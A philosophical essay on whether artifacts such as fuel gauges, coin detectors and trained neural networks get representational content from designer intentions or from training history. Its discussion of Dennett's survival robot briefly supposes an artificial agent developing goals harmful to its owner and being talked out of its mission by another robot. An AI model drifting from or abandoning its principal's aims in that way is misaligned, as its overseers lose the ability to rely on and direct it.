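# Designer intentions and training history as sources of content in artifacts

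## What is being asked when we ask where an artifact's content comes from?

The content of a state is what the state is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. Beliefs, sentences and maps have content, and many people think the internal states of some machines do too. Where content comes from is an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Artifacts complicate it because their makers and users have purposes of their own. Training has also shaped some artifacts, especially neural networks, in ways their makers did not plan in detail.

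In a traditional fuel gauge, a float rides on the petrol in the tank, an arm links the float to a variable resistor, and the current through the resistor moves a needle across a dial. Suppose the float jams halfway up. The tank drains, the needle stays at "half full", and the car stops. The gauge was plainly wrong, but it is harder to say what its error consists in. The resistor's position determined the current, and the current determined the needle's position, just as the laws of electricity predict. One could describe every part of the car this way without finding a mistake. The needle's position can be mistaken only if it is about the fuel, because only then is there something for it to match or fail to match.

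Philosophers call this kind of failure misrepresentation: a state represents things as being some way when they are not that way. The possibility of misrepresentation is close to a test for content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that we also explain success by correct representation and failure by incorrect representation, as when a man misses his train because he had the time wrong. In the same way, the driver on the motorway ran out of fuel because the needle was wrong.

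Some things are about other things only because people have made them so. By convention, "%" means percent and a red octagon at a junction means stop (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*). Such things have derived intentionality, which is aboutness that depends on the aboutness of someone's thoughts or intentions. ("Intentionality" is the technical word for aboutness in general, not just for intending to do something.) Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on any other aboutness. Shea argues that some intentionality must be original, or the explanation of meaning could never begin. The needle's aboutness looks derived, and the philosopher Fred Dretske made gauges a standard example of things that get their content from people. We can therefore ask why an artifact's state is about one thing rather than another,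 and whether the explanation has to involve someone's thoughts or intentions.

### Why correlation is not enough

Fuel moves the needle, so the needle means fuel in the sense that smoke means fire, measles spots mean measles, and twelve rings in a stump mean twelve years of growth. Philosophers call this natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories notes that natural meaning cannot be false. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Natural meaning therefore cannot explain how the needle could be wrong about the fuel.

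Making the idea more precise does not help. One crude causal theory would be that a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Half a tank of petrol put the needle at the halfway mark on most days, but on one day a jammed float did. On this theory, the position therefore cannot mean "half a tank". At most it means "half a tank or a jammed float", which was true on the motorway, when the float had jammed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories gives a similar example, in which Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory makes it a belief about a cat or a small fox, so her belief is true. The theory leaves no room for error, because anything that causes a state becomes part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this difficulty in the 1980s,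 called it the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a claim of the form "A or B".

One might relax "always" and ask only for a correlation, so that the state makes some condition more probable. Then the problem gets worse. For any state r and any conditions A and B,

P(A or B | r) ≥ P(A | r),

so if the content is whatever the state makes most probable, "A or B" can never lose to "A". The causal chain makes trouble too. Between the petrol and the needle lie the height of the float, the setting of the resistor and the current, and the needle correlates better with the current than with anything in the tank. If the strongest correlation fixed content, a fuel gauge would be an ammeter, and a nearly faultless one. Shea makes the corresponding point about brains, where a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states. He adds that an animal may rely on a state that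 only slightly raises the chance of a predator nearby, because the stakes are so high. Strength of correlation is simply the wrong thing to look at.

Correlation is still useful. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and finds that people in machine learning commonly apply the word to any internal state that statistically depends on something. That usage lets them study the mathematics of such states without first settling what a representation is, but it gives them no principle for identifying misrepresentation or for picking out one content among many. The paper's example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. She reaches left for things on her right, yet her visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Similarly, if a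 mechanic wires a fuel gauge backwards, so that the needle falls as the tank fills, the gauge is wrong at nearly every level. No information about the fuel is lost, though, since a driver who knew of the fault could still work out the level.

A popular repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as when the light is good or the float moves freely. This excludes the jammed float but not the current, which drives the needle in normal conditions too. The repair also requires an account of which conditions are normal. For a gauge, these are easy to identify as the conditions in which it can do what it is for, but that answer already assumes the gauge has a function.

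### What a function adds

A thing's function is what it is for, and a thing can fail to do what it is for. Correlation does not allow for this kind of failure. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call it damaged.

Philosophers use "function" in two main ways. An item's etiological function is an effect that explains, through past selection or learning, why the item exists or persists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier hearts to spread, so only the pumping is a function in this sense. An item's role function is its actual contribution to a capacity of a larger system, whatever the item's history. Role functions are useful to an engineer who wants to know how a machine works today. They make failure harder to explain, because a part that contributes nothing has no role function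 that it could fail to perform. Some defenders reply that a failing part is one that behaves in a statistically unusual way, and others that biology does not need the notion of malfunction. Ordinary artifacts also have functions, though theorists disagree about how far these come from design, from use or from a history of copying.

Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. In the version given in David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics*, representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and those conditions are their contents.

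The standard illustration is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, the frog's visual system enters a state that triggers the tongue. A dark pellet rolled past the frog has the same effect. As far as correlation goes, the pellet is just another thing that produces the state, and nothing has gone wrong. But frogs have this mechanism today because it fed their ancestors, and pellets played no part in that. This history of selection provides a standard by which the state is mistaken when a pellet sets it off.

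The history can be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories sets out three rival contents for the frog's state: that there is a fly, frog food, or something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, starts from what the frog does with the state. Snapping can feed the frog only if there is food where the tongue lands, so she takes the content to be *frog food*, which makes the frog's response to the pellet an error. Karen Neander starts from what the state responds to. Selection cannot have favoured sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system ever had it, so she concludes that the content is *something small, dark and moving*. On her view, a healthy frog makes no mistake about the pellet, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at the experimenter's hand does.

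The example shows that an appeal to function makes error possible, but it does not settle which cases are errors. To settle that, we also have to say which function fixes the content and how to describe that function, and the same is true for machines.

A second complication, which matters more for artifacts than for frogs, is that people can give things functions. When we say that a laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor, we might mean only that its designer or user intended it for that. Functions of this kind cannot explain original intentionality, because they depend on intentions, which are already about things. Shea therefore leaves design out of his account of underived content, though he counts it as a genuine source of functions. The fuel gauge can still have real content, and its needle can be objectively wrong, even if the standard for error comes from the people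 who built it.

### A gauge and a trained network

Those people knew each part of their gauge. Someone chose the float, worked out the resistor's range and painted the marks on the dial, so there is a fact about what the designer of each part intended.

A neural network comes about differently. It is in effect a very long calculation. Numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The final output is also numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

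Training improves them by small corrections. Engineers choose a training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the network to reduce or increase. Here it could be the gap between the network's probabilities and the correct labels. After each batch of examples, a program works out for every weight whether a slight increase would widen or narrow the gap, and then shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

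new weight = old weight − (small step size) × (rate at which the gap grows with that weight).

Then it takes the next batch. After a very large number of these steps, the answers become good. Language models, which are networks trained on text, learn in the same way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and how the training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and then updates the weights to make that token more probable in that context. The largest models have more than a hundred billion weights.

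No one specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to, yet these units come to respond to recognisable things. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a network that learns to classify images from raw pixels may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. Programmers once had to craft such features by hand.

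The disjunction problem arises again when we ask what these states are about, even though "edges" seems a natural answer. Baker and colleagues observe that a so-called edge-detecting cell in the brain's visual cortex correlates with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects and with small elements of texture. The content of an edge-detecting unit in a network is just as unclear. Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to networks directly. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations between a model's internal activity and properties of interest grows with the model's size. If a network is big enough, a researcher who looks for a state that correlates with some property will probably find one, whether or not the state has anything to do with that property.

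We would explain less about an artifact's failures if we avoided the question of where its content comes from and spoke only of weights and activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that carries out a procedure almost perfectly but treats two different inputs as the same. It is natural to say that the relevant internal state misrepresents the two inputs, and this may help explain why the network then gives the wrong label. If this is a real explanation, the internal state must have content that comes from somewhere.

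An artifact's content has two main candidate sources. On the intention-based account, the intentions of its designers, deployers or users determine its functions, and those functions determine its contents. On the training-history account, a trained system's internal states have the functions and contents for which training selected them.

Only designer intentions could give the fuel gauge its content, since nobody trained it. A trained network has both designers and a training history, but either source can be present without the other. Shea imagines engineers who design a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. The robot has a function by design, although no run of past successes could have reinforced it. An edge detector deep inside an image classifier may be the reverse case, with many past successes but no designer who had it in mind.

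### What a designer may intend

"The designers intended it" can mean several things. Suppose a company builds a language model to answer factual questions. Answering them is the system-level function the staff intend the model to have. One of them may add a filter to catch insults before they reach the customer, which gives that part a component-level function. The staff also choose a training objective, intending training to make the correct next token more probable. Finally, a programmer may stipulate what a state means, for instance that a 1 in a certain database field means the account is closed.

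These intentions are easy to confuse, partly because they fit together in the fuel gauge. The engineers wanted drivers to know how much petrol they had, so they included a float to follow the level and marked the middle of the dial "½" to mean half a tank. The gauge had no training objective. In the language model, the intentions differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions such as producing text that describes the world accurately. A model can predict the next token correctly and still describe the world inaccurately, for instance when the training text contains a falsehood. Shea separates designing a system to produce certain results from intending a representation to have a certain content. In the second case, the content comes directly from the person's intention and need not depend on any function.

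The separation matters for the intention-based account because the company's staff can have clear intentions about the whole model and its training objective without ever having thought about the particular internal state whose content is in dispute. Anyone who appeals to the staff's intentions has to explain which of those intentions gives that state its content, and how.

The dispute is primarily about an artifact's internal states and only secondarily about its printed outputs. A sentence on a screen is a poor test case because its words already have meanings in a public language, so a reader can understand it whatever produced it. The same sentence would be just as readable if ants happened to trace it in the sand. A photocopier raises no puzzle, since the text it copies has an author, but a language model mostly produces new sentences with no identifiable author. Coelho Mollo and Millière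 therefore start with the model's internal states. On their view, if these states have meaning that does not depend on an interpreter, and if they help to produce the text, then the text can get its meaning from them. They call such meaning "intrinsic", which is a weaker condition than original intentionality. For example, most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium. Their thoughts are about it without anyone's interpreting them, but only by way of what other people thought and said.

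Having content does not amount to understanding or consciousness either. A fuel gauge can indicate how much petrol is left without understanding what petrol is. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or know what their own outputs mean, and they doubt that meaningful internal states would be enough for that. Shea sets consciousness aside for a related reason. A person walking down a busy street constantly adjusts her gait to the path and the people around her, using states that track both, mostly without being aware of it. Those states can be right or wrong about where the kerb is, and we can ask what makes them right or wrong without first having a theory of consciousness.

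## Do artifacts only borrow their content from people?

Many philosophers hold that an artifact's states are about things only because people's thoughts are. If they are right, the intention-based account has no rival for artifacts, and a trained network gets its content from people just as a fuel gauge does. John Searle, the best-known defender of this view, compares three remarks in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A man who says he is thirsty ascribes to himself a state that really is about drinking. A teacher who explains that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" also ascribes real meaning, but the French words have it only because French speakers use them that way. A gardener who calls his lawn thirsty ascribes no real meaning, since grass has no desire to drink. Searle calls the first kind of intentionality intrinsic, the second derived, and the third "as-if".

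Searle's earlier book *Intentionality* (1983) explains how speakers give content to sounds. The belief that it is raining is true if it is raining and false otherwise. A speaker who says "it is raining" and means it intends the sounds she makes to be true under that same condition. Their acoustic properties alone could not make them true or false. Searle thinks computers borrow their content in much the same way. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) summarises his argument as the claim that a computer's intentionality is parasitic on that of the programmer who designed the program.

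Searle's main reason for thinking that machines have only borrowed content is the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters with others. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he thinks this would still be true if cameras fed the room and its output steered a robot. But the argument is about understanding, which content does not require. One could accept everything Searle says about the man and still ask whether a history of training might make some state inside a machine correct or incorrect.

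John Haugeland spoke of "original" intentionality where Searle spoke of "intrinsic", and Haugeland's is the safer word. A thing's intrinsic features don't depend on anything outside it. Original intentionality only has to be independent of other intentionality, so it may still depend on a creature's surroundings or past. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use an example of Haugeland's to show why machines seem to lack original intentionality. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for people to read. If someone loads the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might imagine a person at the other end, but the computer is still a tool, and its only goal is one we gave it. A chess computer is a slightly harder case, because it has the goal of beating its user and some of its states represent positions on the board. Most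 people will still call it a toy, with a borrowed goal and borrowed representations. Dennett and Haugeland remark that this is a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". The machines in these examples get their goals from us, but that does not show that every machine must.

### What a gauge borrows

Fred Dretske agreed that gauges borrow their content, but he specified more exactly which part they borrow. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) divides representational systems into three types. In the first, people supply everything. Dretske imagines using coins and popcorn on a table to show how a basketball play went. A coin stands for a player because someone says so, and it shows where the player was only if that person moves it correctly. Gauges are of the second type. A fuel gauge's needle moves with the fuel level whether or not anyone cares, and people only give it the job of indicating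 that level. In the third type, both the dependence and the job are natural.

A gauge acquires its content in stages. Before anyone has a use for it, a working gauge indicates, in the sense of natural meaning, the fuel level, the electrical current and the twisting force on the needle's mounting. Dretske says that it could not indicate the fuel level without indicating the other two. Someone then gives the needle the job of indicating one of these conditions, for example by painting fuel marks on the dial and fitting the gauge where a driver will look. An electrician could have given the same instrument the job of indicating current. The needle's halfway position now represents half a tank, because that is what it would indicate if the needle were doing its job properly. If the float jams, the needle stops indicating the fuel level but still has the job of indicating it, so it misrepresents.

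In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske holds that a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property. He calls the representation conventional if the function comes from designers, builders or users, and natural if it does not. In his view, natural selection gives the senses their functions, and individual learning gives concepts theirs.

Learning can give a state a function that nobody assigned to it. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in its brain correlates with the light, and at first that state has no connection to the lever. As the rat learns, the state comes to trigger pressing because it correlates with the light. A state that occurred at random would not have predicted when pressing brings food. On Dretske's account, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. If a reflection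 later triggers it, it misrepresents, and we can say so without mentioning anyone's purposes. The experimenter has purposes, but they are not what makes the rat's state about the light.

Dretske's position is thus more open to original intentionality in machines than Searle's. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) quotes Dretske's remark that we could in principle create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it at the moment of creation. A new robot would have only borrowed content, however well its engineers had built it, and would have to acquire original content later. Dennett finds this odd. If engineers can install the same structures that learning would have produced, he sees no reason for the robot's own past to count and the engineers' work not to. He also doubts that there is a threshold at which borrowed content becomes original. Dretske's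 theory leaves room for training a network to count as learning in his sense, though whether it does is a further question.

### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett's main reply to believers in original intentionality began with an argument over a vending machine. Dennett recounts in *Evolution, error, and intentionality* (1990), a chapter first published in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that he suggested to Jerry Fodor and some other philosophers that they start with the simplest case of misrepresentation he could think of, a coin tester that accepts a slug (a worthless disc that passes for a coin). Fodor immediately called the case irrelevant because he thought Searle was right that such artifacts had only derived intentionality. Dennett decided to grant this and see where it led.

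Dennett describes a soft-drink machine in the United States with a standard device for accepting quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a state he calls Q, meaning roughly "genuine US quarter here now". Sometimes a slug puts it into Q, and sometimes it rejects a good quarter. We call these mistakes, but as with the jammed float, the device still obeys physical laws, and the laws by which quarters produce Q also guarantee that objects of some other kind, K, will produce it. If K-objects became common, the owners would buy a better detector, forgers would make better slugs, and at some point further improvement would not be worth the money. According to Dennett and Haugeland, only the shared intentions of designers, builders, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

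Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, because American mints struck them from US quarter stock. The detector therefore accepts them. But in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is a kind of slug. The physical state that a quarter-balboa triggers used to be an error and now counts as correct, and the opposite is true for US quarters, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

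For Dennett, what the state means when the first quarter-balboa drops in depends on whether someone selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. He does not think the machine's counter matters, even though it stands at 1,435,792 after perhaps ten years of service and nobody resets it for the move. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for that ability, its first acceptance is correct. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. People nearby may soon notice what it can do and put it to work, and from then on the state means "quarter-balboa".

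Dennett then argues, against Searle in particular, that the original designers' intentions cannot give the state its new meaning, because the designers may have known nothing about the new use. The new users need not form a definite intention either. They may just fall into the habit of relying on the machine, much as early breeders changed their animals without planning to. An intention-based account can easily accommodate the first point by counting users' intentions as well as designers'. The second is harder to accommodate, because "intend" would have to cover a habit that nobody has ever thought about.

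Fodor can accept everything Dennett has said about minds so far. Dennett next imagines zookeepers who rescue some frogs from extinction and feed them by launching pellets past them. After some generations, there are frogs that have never seen a fly. Frogs that are better at spotting pellets eat more and leave more offspring, so selection has now favoured pellet detection. It would be strange to insist that the frogs' visual states are still about flies. Dennett thinks it would be equally strange to ask exactly when the content changed.

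Dennett then turns to people. Suppose Jones wakes on a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, and one trots past his window. Fodor, Searle and Dretske hold that there is a fact about what Jones really believes at that moment, whether or not anyone could discover it. Dennett and Haugeland describe the disagreement as being over whether human beings are just fancier coin detectors, and Dennett says they are. He thinks that when a state's history leaves its function open, nothing deeper settles what the state means, whether it is in the frog, the machine or Jones.

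### A robot to carry its owner to 2401

A believer in original intentionality could reply that Dennett has only shown that artifact content is shallow. His survival robot thought experiment is meant to block that reply. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. Your children and grandchildren will have died before then, and your later descendants may not care about you. A fixed installation could power the capsule, but someone might build a motorway through it. You therefore put the capsule inside a large mobile robot that can look for energy and avoid danger by itself.

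While you are asleep inside the robot and everyone who built it is dead, it will meet situations you could not foresee, so it will need sensors and some way to plan. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete with other robots, form alliances with some of them and risk being cheated. Dennett expects it to develop subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century and some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

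If all artifact content is borrowed, then everything this robot's states are about, they are about by courtesy of you. Dennett calls this position client centrism, and argues that anyone who accepts it must accept the same about people. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The robot's states have content only because its owner had it built to serve the owner's survival.
2. If a thing's states have content only because something designed it to serve a further end, that content is derived.
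3. So the robot's content is derived, however far its projects drift from what the owner wanted.
4. Natural selection designed human beings, in the first place, to preserve their genes, and human states have content only because of that design.
5. So human content is derived too, from natural selection.

Dennett does not think this makes our thoughts any less real. He says the reader can either accept the conclusion or go back and deny that the robot's intentionality is second-rate, and he recommends the latter. Either way, the supposed gulf between people and artifacts disappears. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the argument with a shopping list. If you write the list down, the ink has derived intentionality. If you memorise it instead, whatever stores it in your brain has, on Dennett's view, the same status as the ink.

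Philosophers mostly ignored the step about genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says this puzzled him because the biology behind it is uncontroversial. He may well be right about the biology, but it supports only the first half of premise 4. The fact that selection shaped our bodies and brains does not settle whether our thoughts get their content from selection, or in what sense they would be borrowing it.

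### What selection could lend

A shopping list borrows its content from the shopper. She thinks about milk and writes "milk", and the ink is about milk because her thought was. Selection has no thoughts, so it has no content to pass on. The word "derived" in the argument above is therefore ambiguous. In the semantic sense, a thing's content is derived if it depends on the content of someone's thoughts or intentions. In the historical sense, the content only has to depend on some outside process that shaped the thing.

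If "derived" has the semantic sense throughout, the robot's content may well be derived, but premise 4 no longer leads to the conclusion. The argument does go through if the word has the historical sense throughout, but then the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. Content that comes from a mindless process of selection does not depend on any other aboutness, so it still counts as original. Teleosemantics gives much the same account of human thoughts, and it is usually presented as an explanation of original intentionality. The argument has to switch senses partway through to conclude that a thought's content is borrowed in the same way as the content of ink on a list.

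Dennett would deny that there are two senses here. In a 1987 passage quoted by Nanay, he says that our intentionality comes from the intentionality of natural selection, which is "just as real" but harder to see because it works so slowly. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, adds that selection and engineers differ only in degree. Some engineers have brilliant insights, but others adopt whatever solution occurs to them, with no guarantee that it is good. This is fair about foresight but less convincing about content, since even the least insightful engineer who builds a coin detector has thought about coins.

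Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, traces the disagreement to the order in which Dennett takes his "stances". Taking the design stance means explaining a thing by what its parts are for, and taking the intentional stance means explaining it by what it believes and wants. Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic, so we have to interpret even natural design as if it were the work of a mind, and interpretation always leaves some freedom. This would let "derived" keep a single sense, because selection and the engineer would have purposes in the same way. But it is circular, because selection's purposes depend on interpretation by people, whose own content depends on selection. Dennett can accept the circle because he thinks there is no deeper fact. His view therefore doesn't explain what makes a state wrong whatever we say about it.

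### Nanay, Bennett and Dennett's answer

Nanay reads "derived" in roughly the historical sense, as "at least partly explained by something external", but points out that a partial external explanation is not enough to make something derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A programmer's design, by contrast, is enough to explain why a program has its function. Nanay gives two reasons for doubting that selection provides a comparable explanation for us.

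The first objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring. A mutation gives one of them a useful trait, and the other, which lacks it, dies. The survivor then has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it because a mutation produced it in her mother and she inherited it, and she would have it whether her uncle had lived or died. If selection never explains why creatures have their traits, it cannot explain why we have thoughts. Karen Neander replies that selection which accumulates changes over many generations does help to explain traits, and Nanay counts an earlier paper of his own among the replies to Sober. This objection therefore shows only that Dennett relies on a disputed claim.

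Nanay's second, more fundamental objection concerns how we sort things into types. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles because someone designed it, or its type, to do so. Selection acted on my ancestors' hearts and not on mine, so to explain why my heart has the function of pumping blood, we need a reason to count it as the same type of thing as theirs. That reason can't be a shared function, because function is what we are trying to explain. It can't be shape, because fish and crocodile hearts have different numbers of chambers and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent is not enough, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share a line of descent but are not the same type of thing. Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we can define "recent" only by asking when selection began to favour a different effect, which again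 relies on function.

If this argument works, it counts against every etiological account of function, and so against much of teleosemantics, not just Dennett's account. But a defender has a decent reply. She can trace a line of copied structures and identify the stretch over which the structures persisted because of a certain effect, such as moving blood. This is a causal question that she can answer before calling the effect a function. Nanay claims only that Dennett's argument for putting minds and machines on a par fails, not that computers cannot think.

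Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects from a position much closer to Dennett's own. He agrees that what an animal believes is not intrinsic to it, because it depends on how the animal deals with its surroundings. But depending on one's surroundings is different from borrowing content. Bennett suspects that Dennett is confident about borrowing partly because the opposite extreme, on which beliefs depend on nothing outside the believer, is weak. One can reject that extreme and still deny that every case of aboutness comes from something else's aims.

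Bennett also thinks that we can find errors without looking at evolution. Suppose an animal that snaps at flies sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark. To decide whether it thought it was getting a fly or only something small and dark, he suggests looking at what else it does. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it evidently wants flies and not bark, which is a reason to say that it was wrong about the bark. This method requires an animal with a fairly rich range of behaviour, because Bennett allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it unites episodes that have no simpler description in common. He would not allow it where a single stimulus always produces a single movement.

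The vending machine fails that test, and Bennett finds three faults with it as a model of the mind. First, it doesn't match the case of animals, because what its owners want from it is a fact about the present, whereas what selection favoured is a fact about an animal's origins. Second, the machine is so simple that we lose nothing by saying it makes no errors. Third, it has no goal. It does nothing to get coins into itself, and if its goal were to get rid of bottles, slugs would serve as well as quarters. A thermostat is a better model in this respect, since it does something to bring about a certain temperature.

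Dennett replied that he had deliberately chosen a very simple machine so that everyone would agree that only its users' purposes could make any of its responses errors. He could then challenge his opponents to say what a more complicated system has that would bring in a different principle. This reply resolves the third fault but does less to address the second, because Bennett had in effect met the challenge by pointing out that a complicated animal has other behaviour to check against. Dennett answers that what one theorist treats as a unifying concept, another can treat as shorthand for a list of simple reactions. The fly-catcher might then be no more than a bundle of detectors as simple as a coin detector. That is possible, but it has to be shown case by case.

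The two end up with similar positions, though Bennett gives evolution a different role. He uses it to explain why we can trust that an animal that has climbed and swum for its food will also dig for it: selection kept the mechanisms that fed its ancestors. Individual learning would support the same prediction, and an animal that could learn but had never evolved is biologically absurd but not contradictory. He concludes that intentionality rests on learning or evolution, and that either is enough. This matters for artifacts because a machine with no ancestors can still have learned something.

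### Caused by a designer, or constituted by an intention

Client centrism also relies on an ambiguity about what designers do. A designer may cause a state to have its content by building something that then acquires it. Or the designer's intention may constitute the content, meaning that the state's having that content consists at least partly in someone's intending it to. One way to tell these apart is to imagine a different intention while holding everything else fixed.

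People's intentions partly constitute the content of a fuel gauge's needle. If everyone who made or used the gauge had only ever wanted to measure current, the needle would be about the current, even with the same float, wire and dial. A jammed float would then cause no error, because the needle would still match the current. In the rat experiment, the experimenter chose the light, the lever and the food, and without her the rat's brain state would never have acquired its function. But on Dretske's account, the state would still be about the light if she had run exactly the same sessions to find out whether rats like a new brand of pellet, with no thought of what they might learn about the light. She caused the state to have that content, but her intentions don't constitute it.

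Like the gauge, the coin detector borrows its content from people, but the people whose intentions count can change. Its designers intended it for US quarters, but in Panama its state is about something else.

Probably only some of the survival robot's states borrow their content from people. Its engineers may have calibrated a sensor to show how much power is left, and the sensor's readings would be about power because they intended them to be. But suppose that in its second century, after other robots have cheated it, the robot develops a state that separates those that keep bargains from those that do not. The owner caused that state, since it would not exist without him. But he never had such robots in mind, and it is hard to see how his wish to wake up in 2401 could make the state about cheating. Premise 1 says that the robot's states have content only because its owner had it built.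 This is true as a claim about causes, but it does not show that the content is borrowed in the semantic sense. A claim about what constitutes content would need an argument beyond the fact that the robot is an artifact. The same goes for a trained network, whose engineers chose the data and the training objective and so helped to cause every state in it.

### Words from a machine with no intentions

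Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take up Searle's theme with a different argument. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they conclude that what a language model prints has no literal meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had every reason to understand it differently. They extend the point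 to unambiguous words, since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and something has to settle which one the speaker is using. Sita has the required intention if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". She need not be consciously thinking about language.

One reply is that a speaker can rely on her community instead. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe someone who picked up the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page and whose only belief about Peano is false. She still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a language model gets its words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor, so even relying on others requires an intention to use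 the word as they do.

Chatbots seem to make sense because readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. They treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, and they often learn something true by doing so.

Even if all this is correct about printed words, the states inside a model may still have content, because the first premise does not apply to internal states. Sita's word means the animal because her concept does, and her concept does not need a further intention to give it content. If it did, that intention would need another intention to give it content, and so on without end. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore have to accept that some states have content even though nobody means anything by them. To reach their conclusion, they must show that a language model has no states of this sort that could explain its words as Sita's thought explains hers. Their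 second premise is meant to show this, but the evidence for it is weaker.

One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the activity for "bat" differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. This difference removes one objection to saying that the states are about animals and cricket equipment, though it does not prove that they are.

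Another reason starts from an imaginary community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if its texts showed the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. That may be so, but a coin detector fresh from the factory is physically identical to one that the Panamanian government ordered, and their states still differ in content. If content depends on history or use, identical weights do not guarantee identical content, so the matching weights would not show that either model lacks content.

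They also argue that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so that if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about how tokens go together. This argument bears more directly on internal states, but anyone who accepts it already accepts that training history helps determine what those states are about. The remaining disagreement would be over which content that history supports. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish predicting the next token from describing the world accurately, which is one reason to think the content need not be about tokens.

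A machine can have borrowed content without having intentions of its own. The coin detector has no intentions, but its state Q still means that a quarter has dropped in because its owners rely on that state to detect quarters. A language model's internal state could borrow content in the same way if the model's designers or users gave that state a function.

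## What gives an ordinary artifact its function?

The new owners of Dennett's vending machine in Panama changed what its state Q meant by relying on the coin detector for a different job. If content depends on function in this way, we need to know what gives an artifact its function before we can say what its states are about. For a long time, philosophers hardly discussed this question. Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, suggests some reasons. The modern debate about function began in the philosophy of biology, where purposes without a designer seemed mysterious, while the purposes of artifacts seemed to come straight from the people who made them. Functions that depend on intentions were also no use to philosophers trying to explain original intentionality.

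### What someone intends it to do

According to the intentionalist theory, an object has the function of doing F if and only if someone designs, makes or uses it with the intention that it do F. On this theory, an object can acquire a function immediately, as the heel of a shoe does when a woman uses it to hammer in a nail. Karen Neander thinks that the parts of a frog need a long history of selection to have functions, but that artifacts do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she holds that it is enough for a designer to believe or hope that a thing will have some effect and to select it for that purpose.

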